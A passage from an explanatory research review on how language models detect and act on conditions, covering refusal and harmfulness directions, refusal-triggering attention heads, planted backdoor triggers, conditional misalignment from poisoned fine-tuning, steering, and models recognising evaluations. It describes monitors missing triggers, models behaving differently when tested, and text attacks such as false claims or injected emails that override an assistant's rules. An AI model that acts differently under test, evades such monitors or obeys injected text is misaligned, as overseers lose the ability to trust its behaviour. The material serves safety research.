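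Zhao and colleagues found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal were nearly unrelated, with a cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2. But steering along either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two directions do different things. The researchers therefore added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. On harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

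The change to "Certainly" is good evidence, because a vector that merely promoted refusal words would not produce it. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because "No" is a refusal word and the refusal direction could favour it regardless of what the model had judged. A reader raised a similar problem in the comments under *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' post on the forum LessWrong. The researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting refusal tokens, and that it remains an open question whether models represent declining to answer as a concept.

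Zhao and colleagues' page on the work also describes Latent Guard, a monitor that reads the harmfulness signal. It correctly classified 75% of the harmful requests that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests. Training a model to accept harmful instructions left the signal largely unchanged. A model can therefore comply with a request that it still represents as harmful. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that tries to tie the two signals together.

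Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied across categories of risk, while refusal directions were more consistent. This is almost the reverse of what Thavarasa and Sukumar found for rules in prompts, where the verdict still worked after the answer words changed but the action stopped working. The difference may come from training. A model that has learned to decline many kinds of requests with the same few phrases can use a direction tied to those phrases, and that direction will look general as long as the phrases stay the same. A fairer comparison would be to tell the model to answer harmful requests with an unfamiliar word, such as "owl", and test whether the refusal direction produces that word.

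### Detection without refusal

Models that refuse a harmful request in English sometimes answer it in a language with less training data. They might fail to detect the harm in that language, or detect it and not act on it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined both possibilities in a model that handles English and several Indian languages. A probe for the prompt's language was 99.6% accurate at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% by layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing. So the middle layers represent a request in a form that depends less on its language.

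Harmful and harmless requests were also furthest apart in the middle of the model, at layer 9, where their averages differed by slightly less than one standard deviation. The change in activations that accompanied refusal grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, and its cosine with the harm direction never exceeded 0.10. A model built this way can detect harm in every language and still refuse more often in some than in others. But the harm signal was also about one and a half times as large in English as in any of the Indian languages, which may account for part of the gap in refusals.

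*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the cause of the failures. The practical lesson for a shop that serves customers in several languages is to run the paired refund tests in each one. The "dog" and "cat" rule did work the same way in six languages, but its answers were always the same two English words.

Political censorship also illustrates the gap between detecting a topic and acting on it. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked open models about subjects censored in China, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and about comparable events elsewhere. Probes separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly in all nine models. But they separated food from technology just as well, and they also fitted randomly shuffled labels on the training prompts, because 48 prompts are easy to divide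 in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. In a harder and more informative test, probes trained on some of the sensitive topics and tested on another were 94% to 100% accurate at each model's best layer.

The models responded to the topic in very different ways. Yi-1.5-9B refused none of the English questions and 6.2% of the Chinese ones, although probes could detect the topic, so it seems to represent the condition but almost never act on it. GLM-Z1 answered all 32 English questions factually but refused some of the same questions in Chinese, including those about Tiananmen, so its behavior depended on the language as well as the subject. In Alibaba's Qwen family, refusals of 16 Chinese-language prompts went from one to four and then to none over three generations, while the answers' slant towards the Chinese government's position rose to the maximum on the scale. Anyone counting only refusals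 would have concluded that the newest models had dropped the condition.

Frank also tried to remove the direction that distinguished sensitive topics. In the hand-coded replies from the three models other than Qwen3-8B, accurate answers rose from 15 of 32 to 17 and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4, a small change that Frank describes as censorship giving way to accurate answers. Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but began to make things up, for example replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. Frank concludes that this model stores the topic and the instruction to censor it together, which would make them hard to separate. Some of the errors may be damage from the intervention, which subtracted the direction 2 to 20 times over when once would have removed it. But subtracting a harmfulness direction from the same model did not make it describe the wrong events.

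These experiments also tested whether two trained policies rely on the same signal. In four of five models, the direction for politically sensitive topics had a cosine close to zero with the direction for harmful requests. In GLM-4-9B, the cosine was 0.93 for a narrow set of political prompts but only 0.16 for a broader set. A monitor for one policy would therefore usually miss prompts that trigger the other. This result concerns how the models detect these prompts, so both policies could still use the same late components to write a refusal.

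### A head that starts the refusal

In *How Alignment Routes* (April 2026, revised October), Frank looked for the components that make a model refuse after it detects sensitive content. The study used political questions and harmful requests, with 120 pairs of prompts for each of three small models: Qwen3-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B. Each pair had a sensitive prompt and a similar control prompt that the model would answer normally. In Frank's account, the model detects the content, then an attention head in a middle layer (the "gate") starts the refusal, and heads in later layers amplify it.

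Four methods support this account. The simplest measures how strongly each head's output directly favours refusal words over the first word of the normal answer. This method finds the late amplifiers but misses heads that work mainly by influencing other heads, such as the gate. In Qwen, the gate accounts for less than 1% of the total effect measured this way.

The next method takes the direction that separates sensitive prompts from control prompts and pushes each candidate head's output strongly along it, toward the control side. If the model then becomes more likely to respond to the sensitive prompt with the control prompt's answer, the head matters to the choice.

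Frank then swapped the activations of the leading candidates between the two prompts. Let L be the average surprise, or negative log-probability, of each token in the control answer. L is low after the control prompt, where the answer belongs, and higher after the sensitive one. The gap between them is G = L(sensitive) − L(control), and two ratios measure a head's role:

necessity = [L(sensitive) − L(sensitive, with the head's control activation)] / G

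sufficiency = [L(control, with the head's sensitive activation) − L(control)] / G

Suppose L is 1.0 after the control prompt and 2.0 after the sensitive one, and swapping one head lowers the 2.0 to 1.98. That head's necessity is then 2%. A head that has both necessity and sufficiency is a candidate for the gate, while one with necessity but little sufficiency is more likely an amplifier.

The last method removes the gate's output and checks whether later heads push less strongly towards refusal.

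| Model | Attention heads in total | Gate head's layer | Later heads tested | Later heads that pushed less towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 17 | 6 | 5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 13 | 5 | 4, one within the margin of error |
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 13 | 3 | 2 |

The later heads depend only partly on the gate. In a check on 20 pairs in Qwen, removing the gate weakened their contributions by 10.5%. Removing any one of ten random heads at similar depths weakened them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most. In each model, removing the gate moved the one remaining head towards refusal. In Phi, that head was the one Frank had identified as the top amplifier, which doesn't fit a simple chain from gate to amplifier.

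The swaps also had very small effects. For Qwen's gate, the product of necessity and sufficiency before dividing by G was 0.00092. If the two were equal, each would be about 0.03, which changes each answer token's probability by only about 3%. The effect is very unlikely to be chance, since none of 10,000 random reshufflings of the data matched it. But Frank swapped only ten of Qwen's heads, so a stronger trigger could be among the rest. Feed-forward blocks may also matter more than any head, since Qwen's leading blocks scored between 5.2 and 8.7 on a related internal measure, while the gate scored about 2.

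Frank screened nine more models, with up to 72 billion parameters, using every method except removing the gate. Similar candidates appeared, but their effects could be just as small. In Llama-3.3-70B, one candidate had a necessity of 1.3%. Another had a necessity of 2.0% but slightly negative sufficiency, so it did not qualify as a trigger.

### What happens to refusals when the gate is gone

The gate may have internal effects of this size without changing what a user sees. In a first test, Phi-4-mini still refused all 30 harmful requests with its gate head removed, and refusals fell to 18 only when Frank altered 26 heads together. In a larger test, people who didn't know which heads had been altered labelled 198 replies, 33 from each version of the model. Two annotators agreed on 194 of them.

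| Heads altered in Phi-4-mini | Replies that refused, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate head alone | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13, the gate's layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |
| Ten leading heads across several layers | 8 |

With 33 replies per row, losing the gate head could have lowered the refusal rate by anywhere from 0 to 15 percentage points. The groups of heads that span several layers clearly had an effect. Ten heads had a larger effect than 26, possibly because the mixed group of 26 included some that make refusal less likely. In Gemma, altering all the selected heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29, by an automated count.

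Another difficulty is that Qwen refused only 9 of 120 political questions to begin with, and Tiananmen was the only one of 15 categories it refused consistently. Most of the prompts used to locate its gate therefore did not end in a refusal, and the measurements show how the head affects the likelihood of a normal answer.

The October revision describes the gate as an upstream trigger, not a self-contained refusal mechanism. By this report's standards, the head is localized and has some causal effect, but nobody has shown that it decides a later behaviour. Someone with white-box access who removed it from Phi would still be refused almost every time. A monitor that read only this head would also be unreliable. When Frank gave the three models sensitive requests in a simple cipher, the signal the gate reads weakened sharply, and the models mostly tried to decode the text instead of refusing.

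Both this work and the "dog" and "cat" experiment used Qwen3-8B, so a trained rule can be compared with a written one in the same model. Copying the "condition not met" activation from a number rule into a harmful request, or a harmful request's gate activation into a number rule, would directly test whether the two rules share a gate, but neither study tried this.

### Defaults that evidence switches off

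Refusal training gives a model something like the rule "help unless the request is harmful". The default is to act, so a model that misses the condition produces a false permit. "No refund unless the order is under 30 days old" has the opposite default, so a model that misses the date should decline. Two studies from 2026 found a mechanism with this second kind of default, though in a task unrelated to refunds or harm.

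In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Gemma 3 27B sometimes answered yes, but never without an injection. To find out how, the researchers used a separately trained approximation of the model's feed-forward blocks that breaks their activity into many small features. Some features, called gate features, promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. An injection activates features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gate features.

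Returning the gate features to their ordinary values during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their suppressed values into runs without an injection made the model falsely report one up to 25.1% of the time. The gates are therefore an important part of the mechanism, but suppressing them alone usually doesn't produce a "yes". The evidence is also spread across hundreds of thousands of carriers, and removing the leading ones had only a modest effect on detection.

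The default "No" comes from the later stages of training. Before those stages, the model reported an injection in 42.3% of runs that had none. Removing the refusal direction raised correct detections from 10.8% to 63.8% and false detections from zero to 7.3%, while the gate features kept their pattern. The refusal direction therefore influences denials unrelated to harmful requests, which would be expected if it represents a way of answering more than a judgment about harm. But it is not the same as the default "No", which remained after the direction was removed.

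In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads directly, without relying on an approximation. They injected a concept at one of ten marked positions, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". In each of three models, they found 32 gate heads in the middle layers that affect whether the model names any position. They also found one or two router heads in a later layer that help choose which position it names. Setting the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection suppressed reports even when the router heads still had the location.

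The researchers then took the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the position used for the router heads in 38% to 40% of trials and the one used for the gate heads in 3% to 5%. One group of components thus affects whether the models respond and another affects what the response is, which is the kind of separation that the search for an action switch in the "dog" and "cat" experiment failed to find. The separation is incomplete, because both groups influenced how often the models named a position, and Zou and colleagues selected different sets of gate heads for starting reports and for stopping them.

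The likeness to "unless" is only an analogy, because the condition in both studies was a change that the experimenters made to the model's activations, and no prompt contained a rule such as "answer no unless you detect an injection". A model that reads "no refund unless the order is under 30 days old" might set up a default refusal that a recent order date switches off, or it might convert the sentence into "if" and "not" and handle it like any other rule. An experimenter could tell these apart by deleting the order date from the prompt, since a model with a default refusal should still decline.

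### Conditions nobody wrote down

Developers intend a model to refuse harmful requests. Training can also leave it with conditions they don't know about, planted by an adversary or created by accident.

Gaperon's Latin trigger, which switches the model's output from English to another language, is a harmless example of a planted condition. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model uses separate components to process the trigger, studying versions with about 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They patched between prompts with the real trigger and prompts with fake Latin phrases of the same length to find the ten heads that mattered most to the trigger. They then found the ten that mattered most when the model continued an ordinary French or German passage in the same language.

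They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either. The values ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which for lists of ten means three to six shared heads. Chance would give an index below 0.01. The trigger seems to work partly by activating components that the model already uses for French and German. In the 8-billion-parameter model, disabling the shared heads disrupted both the German trigger and ordinary German. Disabling them had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because their training data contained so much French that they default to it.

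The model detects the trigger within the first quarter of its layers, and the later stages look much like normal language processing. A defender who searches for unusual activations could therefore miss the trigger, and one who disables the heads involved could damage the model's German. Nobody has yet established that harmful triggers work this way. If a trigger made a support assistant approve every refund, it might reuse the components that approve legitimate ones, and a monitor on the approval step would then detect nothing unusual.

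Ordinary attempts to make a model safer can accidentally make its behaviour conditional. Earlier research showed that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. One proposed remedy is to mix in harmless training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that this can confine the bad behaviour to certain contexts without removing it.

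In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were normal recipes without fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. When the question was changed to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Asked how to make money quickly, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time if the question mentioned the maritime industry and never if it didn't. The model had generalized the harmful behaviour well beyond recipes, but kept something like the condition "if this is about fish or the sea".

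The condition can also concern format. Models trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations behaved well on standard questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. A system prompt asking for answers in the form of a Python string raised the rate to 25.0%, and to 22.3% when insecure code made up only 20% of the mixture. Models trained on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour after the insecure code also answered the standard questions well, but gave misaligned answers when given code-related cues.

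A paired test varies only a fact that the developer already believes to be relevant, so it can't reveal an unknown condition. For example, if every test request is in plain prose, the condition "if the answer must be a Python string" never holds, and the false-permit rate doesn't measure how the model treats customers whose requests meet that condition. Developers can look for such conditions by repeating their tests with the formats, topics and languages that appear in the training data. Developers who use another company's model usually lack access to that data, but they can at least test the formats their own software uses.

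The wording of a system prompt can become a trigger. In inoculation prompting, developers train a model on examples of bad behaviour with an added statement presenting the behaviour as acceptable there, so that the model doesn't adopt it elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues found that this also prevented bad behaviour on standard tests, but that the behaviour returned when the statement appeared in a later prompt. Innocent statements of a similar form also brought it back, including some with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced the effect without eliminating it. A developer's rule against some behaviour could therefore make a model trained this way more likely to do it, if the rule is worded like the training statement.

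## Changing a condition by steering the model's activations

Copying a whole activation from one run into another only gives the model values that a real prompt produced. In steering, the experimenter chooses the vector and how strongly to add it, so the result can be an activation that no real prompt would produce. This makes it easier to find an intervention that changes the model's behaviour, but the change is harder to interpret.

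### Adding a vector

In additive steering, the experimenter picks a layer and replaces the residual-stream vector h there with

h′ = h + αv

The vector v sets the direction of the push and the number α sets its strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way. The experimenter usually adds αv at every token position.

The standard way to compute v is to subtract one average activation from another, as was done to find the refusal direction. For the refund rule, v could be the average activation on requests about new orders minus the average on requests about old ones. If the model uses that direction to represent an order's age, adding v to a request about a 45-day-old order should make the assistant treat the order as newer. But an average can hide a lot of variation. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites an earlier finding that vectors made this way shift behaviour in the wrong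 direction on 30–50% of inputs.

Strong steering is also a problem because a large α pushes the activations far outside their normal range. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports that stronger steering made models include the target concept more, but steadily reduced their fluency and ability to follow instructions. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than the steering methods tested.

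A change in output therefore counts only if the text is still coherent. Suppose a steered refund assistant writes "order order order" until it runs out of space. It has issued no refund, so a tester who counts only refunds on old orders would record perfect compliance. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, avoid this by labelling the quality of every output and calculating

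genuine compliance = (genuine outputs that follow the system instruction) / (all genuine outputs)

This measure needs to be reported with the share of outputs that were genuine. If 60 of 100 outputs are broken and 20 of the other 40 comply, genuine compliance is 50%, although only 20 of the 100 requests received a usable, compliant answer.

### Steering which instruction wins

Balp-Straffon and colleagues studied the condition behind the instruction hierarchy, which is whether an instruction comes from the system or the user. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain English, and used a program to check which one each response followed. They put one constraint in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. With 50 tasks, 25 combinations of wording, and added control prompts, they had 114,800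 prompts for each of eight models.

The models could follow the constraints. Given only one, they obeyed it at least 94% of the time. When the system and user disagreed, however, obedience to the system ranged from 10% to 96%. Some of that range could reflect a preference for whichever instruction comes first, so the researchers also put both constraints in the user's message and calculated

system authority = (share following the system's constraint when the user contradicts it) − (share following the first constraint when both come from the user)

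| Model | System authority | Effect of the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | adds authority |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | adds authority |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | adds authority |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | little or none |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | little or none |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | reduces authority |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | reduces authority |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | reduces authority |

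Gemma-3-27B's chat format plausibly explains its result, because it has no separate system role and puts the system's text in the user's turn. The two Llama models reversed the hierarchy, as they were less likely to follow an instruction in the system prompt than the same instruction in the user's message. When the user also told them to disregard earlier instructions, they followed the system prompt at most 2% of the time.

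Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts overall, but a probe on its activations at the end of the prompt predicted which constraint would win with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two outcomes) of 0.97. Guessing scores 0.5, but a fairer baseline is a classifier given only the conflicting constraints, their wording and which one was in the system prompt. That classifier scored 0.80, because some constraints nearly always win. The activations therefore added 17 points over this baseline, compared with 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and 16 in gpt-oss-20b.

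This signal doesn't seem to be a general "system wins" flag. In those two other models, probes trained on one category of conflict and tested on another averaged 0.50 and 0.56, close to guessing.

The researchers then steered Llama-3.1-8B on four of the conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They ran each conflict both ways, giving eight cells of 96 samples each. They computed v by training a separate probe on each conflict at layer 12 and averaging the four directions. Genuine compliance with the system rose from 0.132 without steering to 0.395 at α = 5 and peaked at 0.530 at α = 7. Repetition was severe by α = 10.

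Six of the eight cells rose above 0.65, while the other two barely changed. If every output had been genuine, the overall rate would have been at least 0.59. The reported rate was 0.530, which suggests that the quality filter removed more outputs from the six cells that rose than from the other two.

The two failures also raise doubts about what the vector represents. In one, the system required JSON and the user required plain English. When the roles were reversed, steering raised compliance to 0.85. The other failure was one of the two tense cells, and compliance reached 0.95 in the cell with the roles reversed. A vector that represented "follow the system" should work in both directions, as this one did for lists and opening words. For JSON, it may have pushed the model towards plain English regardless of who asked for it.

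Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found a clearer case of this problem in the same model. When the system prompt called for fewer than 5 words and the user asked for more than 30, strong enough steering shortened the answer, as if the model were obeying the system prompt. But steering also shortened the answer when the two instructions were swapped and the user was the one asking for brevity. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthened instruction following regardless of role. A vector that merely made answers shorter would produce much the same result, and a random vector of equal magnitude also had some effect.

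Balp-Straffon and colleagues built their vector from the same four conflicts they tested it on, so we don't know whether it would work on the other 37 conflicts or in another model. All the conflicts concern format, wording or style. The experiment also changed which instruction the model followed, not whether it took a fact to be true. A similar vector might make a refund assistant obey the shop over the customer, but it wouldn't help the assistant work out that an order is 45 days old.

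### Why the best probe steered badly

Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes at layer 12 raised genuine compliance only to 0.156, and it made the model refuse and repeat itself. The researchers' method for calculating this direction may explain why. It starts with the difference between the two groups' average activations, then gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little within each group. The table shows the effect of this weighting, using invented numbers for two independent directions.

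| Direction | Difference between the group averages | Standard deviation within each group | Weight in the probe (difference ÷ standard deviation squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 |

The groups are one standard deviation apart along A and two along B. B therefore predicts the outcome better, and the probe relies on it almost entirely. But if the later layers respond mainly to A, a step of length one along the probe's direction hardly changes the decision, because it moves the activation by only 0.025 along A. The same step moves the activation by almost 1 along B, ten times the usual variation, which could easily disrupt the text. This would explain both the weak steering and the damage, but Balp-Straffon and colleagues didn't test it.

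Another direction, from a single probe trained on all the conflicts together, shows why the quality labels were necessary. At one setting, the checking programs counted 27.6% of outputs as following the system, about twice the unsteered rate. But 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops. Only about 13 of the 768 outputs weren't loops, so at least 199 of the 212 or so counted as compliant were loops. A loop can pass because some checks test whether something is absent. For example, repeated words can count as plain English because they aren't valid JSON.

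A coherent reply can also pass the program's check for the wrong reason. In one example, the user asked how to save money and wanted the answer in the past tense, but the system instruction required the present tense. The steered model answered in the future tense, telling the user that they would not be able to find any practical ways to save. The program recorded a success because it found no past-tense verbs. In another example, the model began its reply with "Hello", as the system instruction required, but then said it couldn't engage in conversation and gave a much shorter explanation than before. Someone who steers a refund assistant would likewise need to read its replies as well as count its refunds.

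### Steering whether the model recognizes a test

A refund assistant might follow its rule only when it detects a test. The shop's tests would then provide little evidence of how it treats customers. Researchers call a model's recognition of a test "evaluation awareness." It is hard to study because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model organism, which is a model trained to have a particular property so that researchers can study it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are under evaluation. Further training taught the model not to mention evaluation in its written reasoning. This gave the model a conditional rule with a visible action,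 which is to print § when it believes it is under evaluation.

The researchers then tried to change the condition with text and with vectors. For the text, they added a sentence to the system prompt saying that the conversation was an evaluation, was not an evaluation, or was a deployment (ordinary use). They derived the vector from pairs of prompts describing the two situations and added it at six layers. The table gives the percentage of answers with the marker for five of the 14 sets of prompts.

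| Prompts | No steering | Text: evaluation | Vector: evaluation | Text: not an evaluation | Text: deployment | Vector: deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 90.6 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 62.6 | 0.9 | 61.0 | 37.9 |
| Formatting tasks (IFEval) | 2.8 | 51.4 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
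| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 0.9 |

A sentence saying that the conversation was or was not an evaluation worked at least as well as the vector on 13 of the 14 sets in each direction, often by a wide margin. Calling the conversation a deployment had much less effect, and the vector worked better on all 14 sets. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a model in deployment can still be under evaluation, so calling the conversation a deployment doesn't establish whether the condition is met. Similarly, a refund prompt that calls an order "recent" would not establish whether the order meets a rule's condition of being under 30 days old.

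The vector's effect was smaller but still informative. The researchers computed the vector from the original Qwen model, before it had learned anything about the marker, so the vector couldn't simply have encoded a preference for printing "§". It must have changed something the trained model had connected to the marker, most plausibly its representation of being tested. The "dog" and "cat" directions, by contrast, may only have favoured one answer word over another.

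Although this vector steered best, it was useless as a probe. Donnelly and colleagues measured how well it told apart prompts that would and wouldn't produce the marker, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing. The vector's median score across four sets of prompts was 0.485 just before the model began to reason. The best of the ten probes they tried reached 0.661. Llama-3.1-8B had shown a similar mismatch, because the direction that best separated the outcomes steered badly. An engineer who finds a vector that controls refunds therefore can't assume it will also work as a monitor.

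Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar split in models without such training. In all six models they examined, a direction computed from 16 pairs of prompts separated test questions from ordinary conversations fairly well at some layer. But the models rarely mentioned being tested. Another model scored each response for evaluation awareness, from 0 (none) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test), and at least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. The direction barely predicted which responses would score higher, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the models random directions predicted the scores at least as well.

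Steering along the same direction still made three of the four steered models talk more about being tested. At the most effective settings, the average score rose by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Results for Qwen3-32B were erratic, and at some strengths and layers it returned empty responses, which the researchers left out of the averages.

These scores measure what the models wrote. Since the direction came from prompts that mentioned an "AI evaluator" or a "real user", steering with it might have made the models more likely to write about evaluators without changing how they treated the question. Donnelly and colleagues' marker is better evidence on this point because it has no connection to the word "evaluation" outside the training documents.

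### How a refusal vector takes effect

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how the effect of a refusal vector spreads through three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They scored every connection between components after the steered layer by how much it contributed to the change in the response. About 10% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect.

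They also compared three ways of making the vector in two of the models, one using the difference between averages and two using training. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42, but they used sets of connections that overlapped by roughly 90% or more. The set found for one vector also worked for the others. So refusal steering seems to use a common route through the model, at least for vectors added at the same layer.

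That route involves many more connections than a single switch would. Ten percent of the connections is about 900 in the smallest model and about 16,000 in the largest.

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether the vector mainly affects the attention scores, which determine where a head copies from, or the values, which determine what it copies. Steering lost only about 9% of its effect on average when they held all the scores at their unsteered levels, but 64% when they held the values fixed. The vector therefore mostly changes what heads copy and has little effect on where they copy from.

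By contrast, in the filter heads that pick a fruit out of a list, the condition determines which item a head attends to. A model following the refund rule has to find the date and the 30-day limit in the prompt, and a steering vector like the one for refusal might leave that search intact but change what the model does with the result. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, so it is unknown whether steering a written rule works this way.

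### Side effects on refusal

A steering vector made for one purpose can also change how a model follows other rules. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards or away from traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, using vectors that were not meant to affect refusal. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded, with and without simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50.

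The meaning of a trait was a poor guide to how steering towards it affected jailbreaks. For example, steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made models harder to jailbreak. The steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction was a much better guide. For one type of jailbreak, it explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in every model except the smallest, where it explained almost none. Vectors that pointed along the refusal direction also made models refuse more harmless requests.

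In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors that a developer might add to improve a product. One made three older models more willing to answer harmless questions. The other made them better at producing valid JSON, raising the share of valid outputs from 61% to 74% in Llama-2-7B. Both vectors also made the models easier to jailbreak, even though the attackers in these tests could only send text. Xiong and colleagues attribute this mainly to the first few words of the response. A vector that favours a helpful or structured opening makes "I'm sorry" less likely, and a model that has started to answer tends to continue.

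If refusal depended on one direction, removing a vector's overlap with that direction should eliminate the side effect. When Li and colleagues removed it, the changes in attack success typically shrank by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead searched for the part of each vector that weakened refusal, and limited how much removing it could alter the intended effect or increase refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests that succeeded across three traits and seven types of test.

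| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Harmful part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors kept 88% to 113% of the intended effect, depending on the model, so the side effect is largely separable from it. But an engineer has to look for the side effect and can't find it using the known refusal direction. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits in one test, attacks almost never worked, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points.

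The shop could have the same problem if it added a vector to make its assistant friendlier or its replies tidier. It would then need to repeat the paired tests for the refund and record rules, even though the vector isn't meant to affect those rules.

### What steering can establish

Additive steering shifts every case by the same amount, so it can override a condition without reversing it. Suppose an assistant's score for "refund" minus its score for "decline" is +4 for new orders and −4 for old ones. Steering that adds 6 to both gives +10 and +2, so the assistant refunds every order. Subtracting 6 gives −2 and −10, so it refunds none. Either way, the order's age no longer affects the decision. By contrast, patching the verdict in the "dog" and "cat" experiment turned "true" into "false" and vice versa.

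If an experimenter steers only requests about old orders, seeing refusals turn into refunds doesn't show that the vector changed the verdict on the order's age. The recall policy, which refunds only old orders, would test whether it did, because the assistant should then decline an old order only if the vector made the order seem new. The nearest equivalent is the role swaps in the experiments on conflicting instructions, where the vectors gave mixed results.

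Successful steering shows that intervening at some point in the model's activations can change its behaviour while the text stays coherent, but not that the model has a gate there. The intervention may create a state that no prompt would produce, or change the answer after the model has judged the condition. It may also disrupt other rules, as the side effects on refusal show.

Steering also requires white-box access, which a customer in a shop's chat window doesn't have. Cheng and colleagues make this point about refusal, noting that people can already get past it with text alone. Text also worked better than steering in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment, where one sentence saying that the model was not being evaluated nearly eliminated the marker. But that sentence was in the system prompt, which the developer controls and a customer normally can't change.

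## Changing a condition with text alone

An adversary without access to a model's activations can still send the model text or plant text for it to retrieve. This text can defeat a conditional rule in four ways.

| What the text does | Refund rule, order 45 days old | Record rule, request from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a false condition look true | The customer says the date on file is wrong and the order is 12 days old | The stranger claims to be the account holder |
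| Makes the model lose a fact | The model uses another date from the order's history | The account has changed hands, and the model goes by the former holder |
| Reduces the influence of the rule | A long conversation leaves the rule with little effect | The same |
| Replaces the rule | A message announces that the shop now refunds everything | A retrieved email tells the assistant to forward the record |

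Only the false claim directly changes the model's verdict from "condition not met" to "condition met". It can therefore work even if the model follows the rule exactly as written. A lost fact can have the same result if the value the model uses instead happens to satisfy the rule. When text weakens or replaces the rule, the model's verdict on the condition may stay correct.

If a monitor inside the model reads "not met" and the assistant issues a refund anyway, the monitor could reveal that the rule has failed. It couldn't catch a successful lie, because the lie makes it read "met" and the computation looks normal.

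### False claims that satisfy the rule

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Follow-Up Effect*, tested such lies on models that approve or deny refunds, insurance claims and similar requests. Each model received written criteria, a fact sheet labelled as verified, and a note labelled as the customer's unverified words. The researchers used 130 requests that the criteria clearly ruled out because one required item, such as a receipt, was missing. They compared a neutral note with notes that each tried one tactic. The table gives the percentage of requests that the models wrongly approved with the neutral note, and the change in percentage points with each tactic.

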